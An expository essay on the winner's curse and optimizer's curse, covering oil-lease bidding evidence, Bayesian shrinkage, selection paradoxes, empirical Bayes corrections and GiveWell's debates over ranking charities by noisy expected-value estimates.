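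Most participants offered between $50 and $75. On average, the company is worth $50 to its owner and $75 to the buyer, so an offer in this range looks profitable. But the owner accepts an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Such a company is worth on average $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses $15 on average. At any price, a buyer whose offer is accepted gets on average three-quarters of what they pay, so the best offer is zero. When Sheryl Weiner, Bazerman and John Carroll had 69 students play the game twenty times, with money at stake and feedback after every round, only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

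Charness and Levin (2007), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, describe the curse as one of the most robust departures from theory in experimental economics. Richard Thaler and Alex Imas recently revisited it in a book on how well the early findings of behavioral economics have held up. In an excerpt published by Fortune (2025), they describe it as one of the early laboratory findings that researchers also observed among experts making high-stakes professional decisions. The book's website offers materials for repeating the experiments, according to the Society of Professional Economists' review, *The Winner's Curse*. The laboratory evidence is strong, but it is less certain that professionals make the same mistake when bidding for oil.

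### Whether oil companies overbid

Thaler distinguishes two ways a winner can be cursed. The winner may lose money by paying more than the item is worth, or may make a smaller profit than expected. Low returns on oil leases could reflect either outcome.

Walter Mead and colleagues (1983), whose results Thaler reports, calculated the returns on 1,223 leases that the government sold in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969. At a discount rate of 12.5 percent, the average lease lost $192,128 in present value. Sixty-two percent of the leases were dry, another 16 percent produced oil or gas but lost money, and 22 percent were profitable. The companies did this badly even though the price of oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, an increase no bidder could have expected.

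Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, analyzed the same sales and reached a different result. Using a discount rate of 5 percent above inflation, they found that the industry as a whole would have made money even if oil prices had only kept pace with inflation. Individual companies may still have bid too much.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau studied 18 companies or groups of companies that had made many bids, 225 on average. For each one, they calculated how its profits would have changed if it had multiplied all its bids by the same number while its rivals' bids stayed the same. If a company had bid optimally, the most profitable multiplier would be one. For 12 of the 18 it was lower, and the median was 0.68. Texaco would have done best by cutting its bids to 15 percent of their actual level. These calculations use outcomes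 that nobody could have known in advance, so a single low figure may reflect bad luck. Bad luck is a weaker explanation for the low median, unless the companies shared it.

Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau also found that winners lost money on average when seven or more companies bid for a tract. Bidders who ignored the winner's curse could be expected to lose money this way, but Kagel notes that the researchers preferred the explanation that companies did not know how many rivals they would face. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so a company could make the right correction for the number of rivals it expected and still pay too much for an unusually popular tract. In the earlier table, companies expecting four bidders would shade their bids by $6.0 million. If ten companies all shaded by that amount, the winner would lose slightly on average.

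Some economists doubt that companies could keep making such an expensive mistake, since they could see their disappointing results and adjust. Thaler replies that rationality is an assumption of economic theory, not an established fact, and that the experiments show how hard the necessary reasoning is. Oil companies also learn slowly from their results. Capen recalled that five to ten years often passed before anyone knew how a lease had turned out, and by then the managers responsible had moved on.

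Another reason for doubt is that oil companies stood to gain from spreading the idea. Kagel points out that talk of a winner's curse could have helped them coordinate, because rivals who believed it would lower their bids. Capen recalled that the researchers at Atlantic Richfield wanted to publish their method because every bidder would be better off if all of them bid less, and that the vice president for research recognized this as "legalized collusion." A company that lowered its bids alone would avoid overpaying but would win few leases. This motive is a reason not to rely on the industry's own complaints about its returns, though it does not undermine the mathematics.

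Joint bids provide evidence of what companies believed. Before 1975, oil companies could legally bid together, which reduced competition and let them pool their signals. Yet in sales from 1954 to 1970, only 18.6 percent of bids by the twelve largest bidders were joint. Hendricks, Porter and Tan argue that fear of the winner's curse can explain this. On a tract with poor prospects, that fear keeps many companies from bidding at all. A company with a high signal can then expect to buy the tract cheaply on its own. Joining a group would reduce the price only a little, and the company would have to share the tract.

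The bidding data fit this account. Companies rarely bid jointly on tracts with fewer than five potential bidders, even though drilling was riskiest on those tracts and pooled information would have been most useful there. If Hendricks, Porter and Tan are right, many companies were already wary of the winner's curse before Capen, Clapp and Campbell published their paper. They could still have overbid, because a company may know that winning suggests its estimate is too high and still subtract too little.

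## Shrinking estimates toward a prior

An oil company may know that winning bidders tend to overestimate but not know how much to subtract, and the manager with ten proposals has the same problem. Subtracting the average disappointment from the leading estimate would be right on average, but it would lower a $25 million estimate by the same amount as a $15 million one. With a prior, the manager can make the size of the correction depend on the estimate.

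### The shrinkage formula

Suppose the true values have a normal distribution with mean m and spread τ, and each estimate equals the true value plus an independent normal error with spread σ. After the manager sees an estimate x, the probability of any true value μ is proportional to how common that value is under the prior, multiplied by how likely it was to produce x:

exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

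The product is another normal curve in μ. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the pull of the prior balances the pull of the estimate:

(μ − m) / τ² = (x − μ) / σ²

Solving for μ gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = m + k(x − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Estimates differ partly because the true values differ (variance τ²) and partly because of errors (variance σ²). The variance of the estimates is τ² + σ², so k is the share of it that comes from differences in the true values.

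The manager's τ and σ are both $4 million, so k is one half and an estimate of $18 million shrinks to $14 million. If the error spread were only $2 million, k would be 0.8 and the posterior mean $16.4 million; if it were $8 million, k would be 0.2 and the posterior mean $11.6 million. The posterior distribution has a spread of σ√k, which is about $2.8 million in the manager's case, so a project with a posterior mean of $14 million could easily be worth $11 million or $17 million.

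### The highest of ten

An example with m = 0 and τ = σ = 1 shows the effect of shrinkage on a chosen option. Each estimate then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. With ten options, the highest estimate is again 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, so it averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18.

The chosen option's true value averages 1.09, half its average estimate, because options with any given estimate are worth half of it on average. Shrinking each estimate by half therefore gives exactly this average. In the manager's terms, the leading estimate averages about $18.7 million and the project is worth about $14.4 million on average.

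The prediction is also right on average whatever the winning estimate is. When the highest estimate is 3, the option is worth 1.5 on average, and when the highest estimate is only 1, it is worth 0.5. Subtracting a flat 1.09 would instead predict 1.91 and −0.09.

Choosing the highest estimate is still worthwhile. The chosen option is worth 1.09 on average, compared with zero for a random pick and 1.54 for the truly best of the ten, so the average regret is 0.45. The table shows how the results for ten options change with the spread of the true values when the error spread stays at 1.

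| Spread of true values (τ) | k | Average highest estimate | Average true value of that option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.34 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.44 | 2.75 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.87 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

### Why choosing does not bring the curse back

A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted figures are only a new batch of estimates, so picking the highest of them should lead to the same problem again. It does not, provided the prior and the error model are correct. The proof, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out, has three steps:

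1. Once the manager has the full list of estimates, the posterior mean of every option is a known number, and so is the identity of the option with the highest one.
2. Given that list, the average true value of the chosen option equals its posterior mean, because that is what a posterior mean is.
3. The expected disappointment, measured from the posterior mean, is therefore zero for every possible list, and so it is zero overall.

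A posterior mean is an average over the true values that could have produced the manager's list of estimates. Picking an option from the list doesn't rule out any of those values, so the average is as correct for the chosen option as for one named in advance. This argument fails for raw estimates, which are right on average only over all the estimates a project might have received, including the low ones that would have kept it from being funded.

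People easily confuse the two averages. The statistician Stephen Senn (2008) compares the mistake to reasoning that because all Greeks are Europeans, all Europeans are Greeks.

A similar argument shows that no rule using the same estimates can do better on average than choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. For any given list of estimates, no other option has a higher average true value.

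### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that this result conflicts sharply with ordinary statistical practice. Researchers who test ten drugs and report only the most impressive will exaggerate its effect, so classical statistics requires a correction for the selection. A Bayesian's conclusion about that drug is the same whether the researchers chose it beforehand or because it had the best result, since posterior distributions are, in Dawid's words, "already fully conditioned on the data".

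The conflict is most striking when the prior is very wide. Then k is close to 1, the posterior mean is almost equal to the raw estimate, and the Bayesian reports nearly the same interval as a classical statistician who ignored the selection. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines asks why an interval that everyone rejects in classical statistics should be acceptable when a Bayesian argument produces it.

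A wide prior asserts that the options' true values differ greatly. In the table above, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values spread out, because real differences increasingly determine which option comes first. If τ were ten times σ, the highest of ten estimates would be only about 0.15 error spreads too high on average. Someone who really believes the differences are that large has little to correct. But people often use a wide prior only to express ignorance, which commits them to the belief that selection adds little bias.

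In *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008), Senn illustrated the Bayesian position by simulating a thousand runs of ten drugs each. The variance of the errors was four times that of the true effects, so k was 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random from each of half the runs, and the drug with the highest measured effect from each of the others. The drugs picked for their high measurements also had higher true effects on average. But the line relating true effects to measured ones had nearly the same slope in both groups, 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the top-ranked ones, so a given measurement predicted about the same true effect however the drug had been picked.

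Senn attributes this to the enormous amount of information that a fully specified prior represents. In the later *Dawid’s Selection Paradox* (2013), he drew samples of true effects from a normal prior to see how large a sample was needed to recover the prior's shape. Samples of 10 and 100 gave poor approximations, and even 1,000 gave only a fair one. Specifying a normal prior with a definite mean and spread is therefore like having seen the true effects of thousands of drugs. Given that knowledge, the results for the other nine drugs in the experiment add nothing.

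The result also assumes that every option has its own true value. Suppose researchers take 200 measurements of a single drug, divide them into ten groups of 20 and report only the highest group average. A Bayesian who sees that figure has to allow for the selection, as a bidder does when ten companies estimate the same tract. García Rasines illustrates both situations with a university that knows the exam grades of only the students it admitted. The university can estimate one student's ability from that student's grade and the prior for applicants, with no further correction, but to estimate the average ability at the school the students came from, it has to allow for the missing low grades.

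Bayesian and frequentist statisticians also differ over which average error should be zero. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) point out in *Inference on Winners* that Bayesian methods remove the winner's curse only on average over the prior. For one fixed set of true values, these methods can leave a bias in either direction. In the example with τ = σ = 1, suppose that all ten options are worth exactly zero. The winner's estimate averages 1.54, and shrinking it by half leaves it 0.77 too high. If all ten were worth 2, the shrunk estimate would average 0.23 too low. These biases cancel out if the prior describes how often such cases occur. If it does not, selection increases the harm from using the wrong prior, and Dawid warned that the sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated".

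### Where the prior comes from

Ben-Haim grants that the Bayesian method removes the curse, but asks where the distributions are supposed to come from. The manager relied on the company's earlier projects. That record needs careful handling because the company adopted only the projects that looked good, and because booked profits include luck, which makes the true values look more spread out than they are.

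Smith and Winkler suggested a hierarchical model, in which the prior mean is uncertain and the estimates provide evidence about it. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, each estimate then shrinks toward a weighted average of the original prior mean and the mean of all the estimates.

Suppose the manager thinks some years bring better proposals than others, and that half of the variance in true values comes from differences between years. Senn's formula for this kind of model shows how the other nine proposals affect the leader, which has an estimate of $18 million:

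- If the other nine estimates average $10 million, the leader's posterior mean is $13.1 million.
- If they average $12 million, it is $14 million, the same as in the simple model.
- If they average $14 million, it is $14.9 million, because this looks like a good year.

The other estimates now affect a project's posterior mean, but having the highest estimate still doesn't. The project estimated at $18 million would have the same posterior mean if one of the other nine had a higher estimate, as long as the average of those nine stayed the same. Senn found it disturbing that the answer can depend considerably on how much one year differs from the next, which the manager must largely judge because a single year's proposals provide little evidence about it.

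With many similar options, an analyst can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The James–Stein estimator is an early version. Charles Stein "shocked the statistical world" in 1955, as *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* puts it, by proving that the standard way of estimating several normal means at once could be improved. In its simplest form, with an error spread of 1 and a prior mean of zero, the 1961 rule multiplies each of n estimates by

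1 − (n − 2) / S

where S is the sum of the squared estimates and n is at least 3. This multiplier is an estimate of k. Widely scattered estimates make S large, which suggests that the true values differ a lot and calls for little shrinkage. If the squares of ten estimates add up to 20, the expected total when τ = 1, the multiplier is 0.6, fairly close to the correct 0.5.

The rule also has a guarantee that does not depend on any prior. Efron and Morris explain that shrinking toward any initial guess gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw estimates, whatever the true values are. For ten options, the expected total is 10 for the raw estimates, and shrinking lowers it to 2 if the guess is exactly right for every option. However, the guarantee covers only the total, so the winner's estimate may still be biased.

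James–Stein shrinkage multiplies every estimate by the same number, which suits a normal prior. Tweedie's formula, the subject of Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), works for a prior of any shape, provided the errors are normal. If f(x) is the density of the estimates, meaning how thickly they cluster around the value x, then

posterior mean = x + σ² × (slope of log f at x)

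The formula follows from the shape of the normal curve. The density f(x) is the average, over the prior, of normal curves centered on the possible true values μ. At x, each curve's slope is its height times (μ − x)/σ². Averaging these slopes and dividing by f(x) gives (posterior mean − x)/σ², which is also the slope of log f. One can therefore calculate the posterior mean from the distribution of the estimates without working out the prior.

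The density usually falls as x rises among high estimates, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. More options have true values a little below x than a little above it, so an estimate of x is more likely to be an overestimate. When the prior is normal, the slope is −(x − m)/(τ² + σ²), and the formula reduces to m + k(x − m).

Other priors lead to different corrections. One of Efron's examples has 5,000 true values from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and normal errors with a spread of 1. The log density of the high estimates falls at a nearly constant rate, so Tweedie's formula lowers all of them by about 1. An estimate of 5 becomes 4, whereas a normal prior with the same mean and spread would have lowered it to 3.

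Estimating the prior from the data works better when there are more options. In *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (2019), Efron simulated 1,500 true values in two separate clusters. The raw estimates had an average squared error of 1. An analyst who knew the exact distribution of true values could have reduced it to 0.563, and one who estimated the distribution from the data reached 0.571. With only 150 options, estimating the distribution gave an error of about 0.64. But when Efron used Tweedie's formula with a fitted curve, small errors in the curve became larger errors in its slope, especially near the extremes. The highest estimate is at an extreme, so this method is least reliable for the option the chooser cares about most.

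The analyst also has to decide which options belong together. Efron notes that an insurer could improve its total accuracy by pooling traffic accidents and flood damage, but would not want flood claims to influence the estimate for a particular traffic case. Pooling suits genetic studies better, because they estimate the effects of many similar variants at once. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts Tweedie's formula with an alternative used in genetics that corrects each variant's estimate separately.

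In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Andrew Gelman recalls arriving at a similar remedy independently of Smith and Winkler. In 2007, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published a paper about decision trees in which chance first determines the situation and the decision maker then chooses between two options. If the two options were equally good in every situation, averaging the higher estimates would overstate the tree's value by about 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error, no matter how many branches the tree had.

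The 2007 paper proposed correcting the bias with either hierarchical Bayes or a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model to estimate the bias. Gelman says that Smith and Winkler made a better case for the problem's importance, and that the two papers treat different cases of one principle. Smith and Winkler considered many options with different amounts of noise, while Gelman and colleagues considered many separate choices between two options.

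### Corrections that need no prior

Someone who distrusts every available prior can instead measure the chosen option again. The error in a new, unbiased estimate did not affect the choice, so the estimate is right on average whichever option was chosen. The only drawback is the extra study. Splitting the original data, with one part used to choose and the rest to estimate, avoids that study but makes the choice less reliable because it uses less data.

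Andrews and colleagues measured that loss with simulations based on JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. Using half the data instead of all of it to choose a site lowered the selected site's true effect on earnings by an average of $514, or more than 26 percent. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid most of this loss by adding a controlled amount of randomness to the selection. They report that their choices are nearly as good as picking the top scorers, and that their confidence intervals are shorter than those from existing methods.

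Andrews and colleagues' own method uses all the data both to pick the winner and to estimate its value. The winner's estimate must be higher than the runner-up's. Given that, it has a normal distribution with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected figure is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of this cut-off distribution. It is too high half the time and too low half the time, whatever the true values are. Using other percentiles in place of the median gives the ends of a confidence interval.

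The size of the correction depends on how close the race was. For the manager's leading project, with an estimate of $18 million and an error spread of $4 million, it works out as follows:

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected figure for the leader |
|---|---|
| $10 million | $17.9 million |
| $16 million | $13.7 million |
| $17 million | $7.7 million |

An estimate with a clear lead needs almost no correction. In a near tie, an estimate just above the cut-off is weak evidence for a high true value, and the corrected figure can fall far below every estimate on the list. Shrinking the estimate toward the manager's original prior gives $14 million in all three cases.

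In JOBSTART, San Jose had a clear lead over the other 12 sites. Its participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group across two years, while the other sites showed little effect. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. Correcting for the winner's curse changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the program really was less effective elsewhere, although they had to reconstruct the trial's standard errors from incomplete records.

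The top estimates are more often close together when there are many options. Andrews and colleagues also studied how to select neighborhoods where children from poor families go on to earn more as adults. Across 50 American commuting zones, the raw estimates put the average gain from moving to the selected neighborhoods at 12.25 percentile points of adult income. The correction lowered this to 8.19 points but widened the average confidence interval from 1.13 points to 21.46. They therefore recommend a hybrid method as the default, which also limits how far the true value can plausibly lie from the estimate. It gave an average gain of 10.27 points and an average interval of 3.58. In Berman and colleagues' simulations of online experiments, the hybrid intervals were still wider than necessary.

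The hybrid method's intervals contain the winner's true value often enough on average over all possible winners, but not necessarily for each particular winner. Some statisticians consider that second guarantee essential. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, illustrate the problem by simulating one option worth 4 and others worth zero, with an error spread of 1. They used a standard method that widens 90 percent intervals to allow for the number of options. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when the wrong option had won. Ordinary intervals never contained it in those cases. They prefer methods that are reliable for whichever option wins, because otherwise a person who picks the wrong option is also likely to be misled about its value. They accept that this standard sometimes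 makes the intervals too wide to be useful.

The manager can't use fresh data on the winner or these intervals to decide which project to fund, because both methods start after the choice has been made. Andrews and colleagues explicitly take the selection rule as given. The corrected figures can mislead someone who uses them to choose again. Suppose the leader's estimate falls from $18 million to $7.7 million because the runner-up is at $17 million. The runner-up may then seem to be the better project, but its $17 million is a raw estimate, and the manager has no more reason to trust it than the original $18 million. Shrinkage lowers both estimates, to $14 million for the leader and $13.5 million for the runner-up, so the leader stays ahead.

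## When shrinkage changes which option is best

Shrinkage does not change the order of the manager's ten projects, because they share one prior and their estimates have normally distributed errors with the same spread. The manager therefore needs the prior to predict what the top project is worth, but not to choose it. Shrinkage can change the order if some estimates are noisier than others, or if some projects come from a less promising class.

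### Why equal noise preserves the order

Shrinkage keeps the options in the same order even if the prior is not normal, provided the errors are normal and have the same variance. When the options are independent, each option's posterior mean depends only on its own estimate, so it is enough to show that the posterior mean rises with the estimate.

To calculate a posterior mean, the manager gives each possible true value μ a weight, which is its prior probability times the height of the normal error curve at x − μ. Raising the estimate x slightly changes this weight at a proportional rate of (μ − x)/σ². The rate is greater for higher values of μ, so weight shifts toward them. Whenever the weights in an average change, the average changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the values in it and the growth rates of their weights. Here the values are the possible μ, and the growth rates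 are (μ − x)/σ². Since x is the same for all of them, the covariance is the variance of μ divided by σ²:

slope of the posterior mean = posterior variance / σ²

A variance cannot be negative, so the posterior mean never falls as the estimate rises. It stays level only if the manager was already certain of the true value. With a normal prior, the posterior variance is kσ², so the slope is k. *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise* (2021) attributes the result to Hatsell and Nolte. In *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, Coey and Hung (2023) conclude that choosing among equally noisy options is trivial, because the highest measurements are the right picks under any prior.

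The general condition is that the error density is log-concave, meaning that the graph of its logarithm never bends upward. Normal errors qualify because the logarithm of a normal curve is a downward parabola. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (Vaeth, 2025) lists the logistic, Laplace and uniform distributions as other examples.

If the error density f is log-concave and x₂ is greater than x₁, the ratio f(x₂ − μ)/f(x₁ − μ) never falls as the true value μ rises. Raising the estimate from x₁ to x₂ therefore never shifts the odds toward lower true values. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2026) uses this to prove that the posterior for x₂ has less weight than the posterior for x₁ below some point and more weight above it. The mean and every quantile of the posterior are therefore at least as high for x₂ as for x₁.

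Vaeth cites a 1981 result by the economist Paul Milgrom implying that this condition on the ratio is also close to necessary. Without it, there is some prior under which a higher estimate is not better news. The earlier example, with errors of exactly 10 in either direction, fails the condition because a distribution with two separate peaks is not log-concave. Heavy-tailed errors are not log-concave either.

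### Estimates with different amounts of noise

Suppose the prior mean is 0 and the true values have a standard deviation of 1. One option has an estimate of 3 with an error standard deviation of 1, so k is 1/2 and its posterior mean is 1.5. Another has an estimate of 5 with an error standard deviation of 3, so k is 1/10 and its posterior mean is 0.5. Shrinkage turns the noisier option's two-point lead into a one-point deficit. That option would need an estimate of 15 to tie.

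Noise has the opposite effect among poor options. If the two estimates were −3 and −5, their posterior means would be −1.5 and −0.5. Someone who had to close one of two programs should then close the one with the better raw estimate, because its poor result is more reliable.

These reversals depend on the prior. In the example with estimates of 3 and 5, the noisier option would rank first if the true values had a spread of more than about 3.3, or if the prior mean were above 2.5. Two people with different priors may choose different options when the noise is unequal, but when it is equal they choose the same one, even though they disagree about its value.

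Review sites face this problem when they rank products with different numbers of reviews. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell compared a restaurant averaging 5 stars over 3 reviews with one averaging 4.75 over 200. The second seems the safer bet, but a ranking by raw averages puts the first on top. Karnofsky then described the formula used by the site BeerAdvocate, which added ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site-wide average of 3.66.

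This is the shrinkage formula with k = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of real reviews. It gives the restaurant with 3 reviews 3.97 stars and the one with 200 reviews 4.70. The first restaurant would need 35 perfect reviews to overtake the second. The choice of 10 reflects a judgment about how much beers differ in quality compared with how much reviewers differ about one beer. Karnofsky recalled that the site had once used a larger number, and that when it lowered the number, lesser-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream ones.

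Economists had proved only for the normal case that a noisier estimate always deserves more shrinkage. Vaeth extended the result to every prior that is symmetric and log-concave, with symmetric errors. The result requires a strict definition of noisier, under which one error distribution is noisier than another if the ratio of its density to the other's never falls as the error moves away from zero. Multiplying log-concave errors by a constant greater than one always makes them noisier in this sense, but adding independent noise does not always.

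When the prior is not symmetric, a noisier estimate can make an option the better choice. Suppose that 99 percent of options are worth nothing and 1 percent are worth 100, so the prior mean is 1. Two options both have an estimate of 2. If the first has an error spread of 1, it is almost certainly worthless, because an option worth 100 would almost never get an estimate that low. If the second has an error spread of 100, the estimate hardly distinguishes the two possibilities, and the posterior mean is 0.62. The second option is better because it could still be one of the rare valuable ones. Priors for charities or inventions may have this lopsided shape.

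### Different priors and safe options

Shrinkage can also reverse the ranking of two equally noisy estimates if their options come from different classes. Suppose the company's cost-cutting projects have been worth $12 million on average and its new products $4 million, with a spread of $4 million in each class and the same error spread as before. A new product with an estimate of $18 million then has a posterior mean of $11 million, while a cost-cutting project with an estimate of $15 million has one of $13.5 million. For the two posterior means to be equal, the new product's estimate must be $8 million higher than the cost-cutting project's. If the analysts could halve the error spread to $2 million, the required difference would fall to $2 million, because the prior gets less weight when estimates are more accurate.

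Classes can also differ in their spread. If the new products had the usual average of $10 million but a spread of $8 million, their k would be 0.8. A new product with an estimate of $16 million would then be worth $14.8 million on average, more than an ordinary project with an estimate of $18 million. High estimates are more credible in a class where high values are common, so shrinkage can favor the class with the wider spread.

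People often disagree about which class an option belongs to. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, from health charities or from charities in general, and noted that nobody had the averages for any of them. A commenter, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread matters. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that it was among the best 5 percent. A typical charity then spends about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Barry thought this was the main point of disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that recommended some charities GiveWell did not.

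Keeping the $15 million that a project would cost is a safe option, which shrinkage leaves at its full value. To beat it, the leading project needs an estimate above

m + (15 − m)/k

in millions of dollars. With a prior mean of $10 million, this threshold is $16.25 million for an error spread of $2 million, $20 million for one of $4 million and $35 million for one of $8 million. If the best of ten equally noisy projects falls short, funding the second-ranked one instead would be worse still.

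### When the error grows with the claim

Karnofsky mainly criticized ranking charities by rough calculations of their expected value. People who did this knew their figures were uncertain, but argued that a charity with a huge estimate would still be an excellent choice even if it wasted 75 percent of its money. Karnofsky replied that the right discount depends on how noisy the estimate is and how far it is from the prior, and that for a rough estimate the discount may be far larger than 75 percent. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) notes that Karnofsky did not directly mention the optimizer's curse. The argument applies even to a donor considering a single charity, so it does not depend on the curse.

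To illustrate the point, Karnofsky took a prior with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and imagined an estimate so rough that the truth could easily be zero or twice the estimate. In the model, the error spread equals the estimate itself, so σ = x. The shrinkage formula then gives

posterior mean = x/(1 + x²)

The posterior mean rises to a maximum of 0.5 at x = 1 and then falls. Doubling a large estimate doubles its distance from the prior mean but quadruples the variance of its error, so the posterior mean roughly halves. An estimate of 100 shrinks to about 0.01, which is less than the 0.5 for an estimate of 1.

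Noise causes this fall, not the size of the claim. If claims of 2 and 10 both had an error spread of 2, their posterior means would be 0.4 and 2, and the larger claim would be better. Karnofsky's model applies to back-of-the-envelope calculations that use very different methods, where a bigger answer tends to come from a less reliable method.

Karnofsky used the model to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can apparently name a number large enough to make paying worthwhile. Someone who gives a claim of one million a 0.01 percent chance of being right would value it at 100, but its value under Karnofsky's formula is about one millionth. On this view, a threat to one person deserves more attention than a threat to a hundred because it is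 more plausible.

In a follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky considered several independent estimates that agree. If K estimates all equal x, the error spread of their average is x/√K, and the posterior mean peaks at x = √K, where it equals √K/2. Four rough estimates of 2 therefore give a posterior mean of 1, while a single rough estimate of 10 gives only 0.1. Karnofsky concluded that when information is poor, a donor gains more by checking a charity's case from different angles than by looking for higher estimates.

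Commenters on the two posts raised several objections. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, agreed that the error should grow with the estimate but doubted that it grows so fast. He suggested that the error might equal half the estimate or its square root. The table compares these options.

| Estimate (x) | Posterior mean if σ = x | If σ = x/2 | If σ = √x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
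| 2 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

Halving the error only moves the peak of the posterior mean, and gives the same results as four independent estimates. If the error spread grows as the square root of the claim, the posterior mean never falls. In this model, it falls for very large claims only if the error spread grows faster than that. Karnofsky answered that with a proportional error, the chance that the right figure is zero or less stays at 16 percent, which seems reasonable for guesswork. With a square-root error, an estimate of 100 would have an error spread of 10, so zero would be ten error spreads away, which is too far for a rough estimate.

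Another commenter, Ron Noble, found it strange that the better a charity looks, the more weight the model gives to the possibility that it is terrible. This happens because the model uses symmetric errors that widen with the claim. Karnofsky's reply suggests a more natural reason for the fall. If a calculation put mosquito nets at $0.0001 per life saved, Karnofsky would immediately suspect a mistake.

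The posterior mean can show the same rise and fall if some estimates may contain blunders, even without assuming that the error grows with the claim. Suppose most estimates have an error spread of 1, but 5 percent contain a blunder that raises it to 100. With the same prior as before, the posterior mean is about 1.5 for an estimate of 3 and about 2.0 for an estimate of 4.5. It falls to 0.4 for an estimate of 6, because a blunder is then the more likely explanation. The mixture of small errors and blunders isn't log-concave, so a higher estimate no longer guarantees a higher posterior mean.

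Carl Shulman objected to using a normal prior, under which the chance that an option is more than seven standard deviations above the average is about one in hundreds of billions. Yet vaccination in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries. Whatever the evidence, someone who held that prior would think a hoax or an error more likely than a charity 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile.

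Shulman also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion. If humanity can survive for a very long time, some past projects, such as the search for dangerous asteroids, did an immense amount of good. Because the prior rules out that much good, it implies that humanity will soon die out or stagnate, and nobody should conclude that from beliefs about charities.

Karnofsky accepted that a normal prior for lives saved was unreasonable, but defended a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. The expected value still rises and then falls under this prior. If the logarithm has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and the error in the log estimate equals the log estimate itself, the expected value peaks at a log estimate of about 1.6 instead of 1. Ord thought even a log-normal prior made successes like the eradication of smallpox too improbable.

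Karnofsky suspected, but had not proved, that the result depends on whether the prior probability of an effect of at least X falls faster than X rises. To see why this matters, suppose a claim of size X is either true or worth nothing, and making the claim is no evidence that it is true. Its expected value is then X times the prior probability that it is true.

- If that probability is 1/X^1.5, a claim of 100 is worth 0.1 and a claim of 10,000 is worth 0.01.
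- If it is 1/√X, they are worth 10 and 100, and the mugger wins by naming a large enough number.
- If it is 1/X, every claim is worth 1. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a prior of this kind, under which the mugger gains nothing by raising the number.

Evidence can change these results, because it multiplies the odds that a particular claim is true. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust large claims with almost no evidence, but some options could still be enormously valuable. Nick Beckstead, another commenter, accepted that a wildly high estimate can count against a charity, but doubted that this made work to reduce the risk of human extinction less cost-effective than health programs in poor countries.

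Donors can accept this argument and still choose the option with the highest expected value. Ord pointed out that Karnofsky was criticizing raw estimates, not the policy of maximizing correctly calculated expected values. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the formula for Karnofsky, thought Ord's point understated the disagreement. He thought people usually can't calculate expected values well enough to rely on them, so they often do better with intuition and rules of thumb.

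### Adding more noisy options

A few large estimates from unreliable methods can mislead a donor, and so can a large number of modest options that are hard to judge. For example, suppose a raffle winner may choose one prize from a book worth 10 and a set of widgets worth 1 each. The winner can estimate the book's value with an error spread of 1, but each widget's value only with an error spread of 4. All the estimates are unbiased, and the winner takes the prize with the highest estimate.

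| Number of widgets | Average highest widget estimate | Chance of choosing a widget | Average true value of the chosen prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1% | 9.9 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 13% | 8.8 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 68% | 3.8 |
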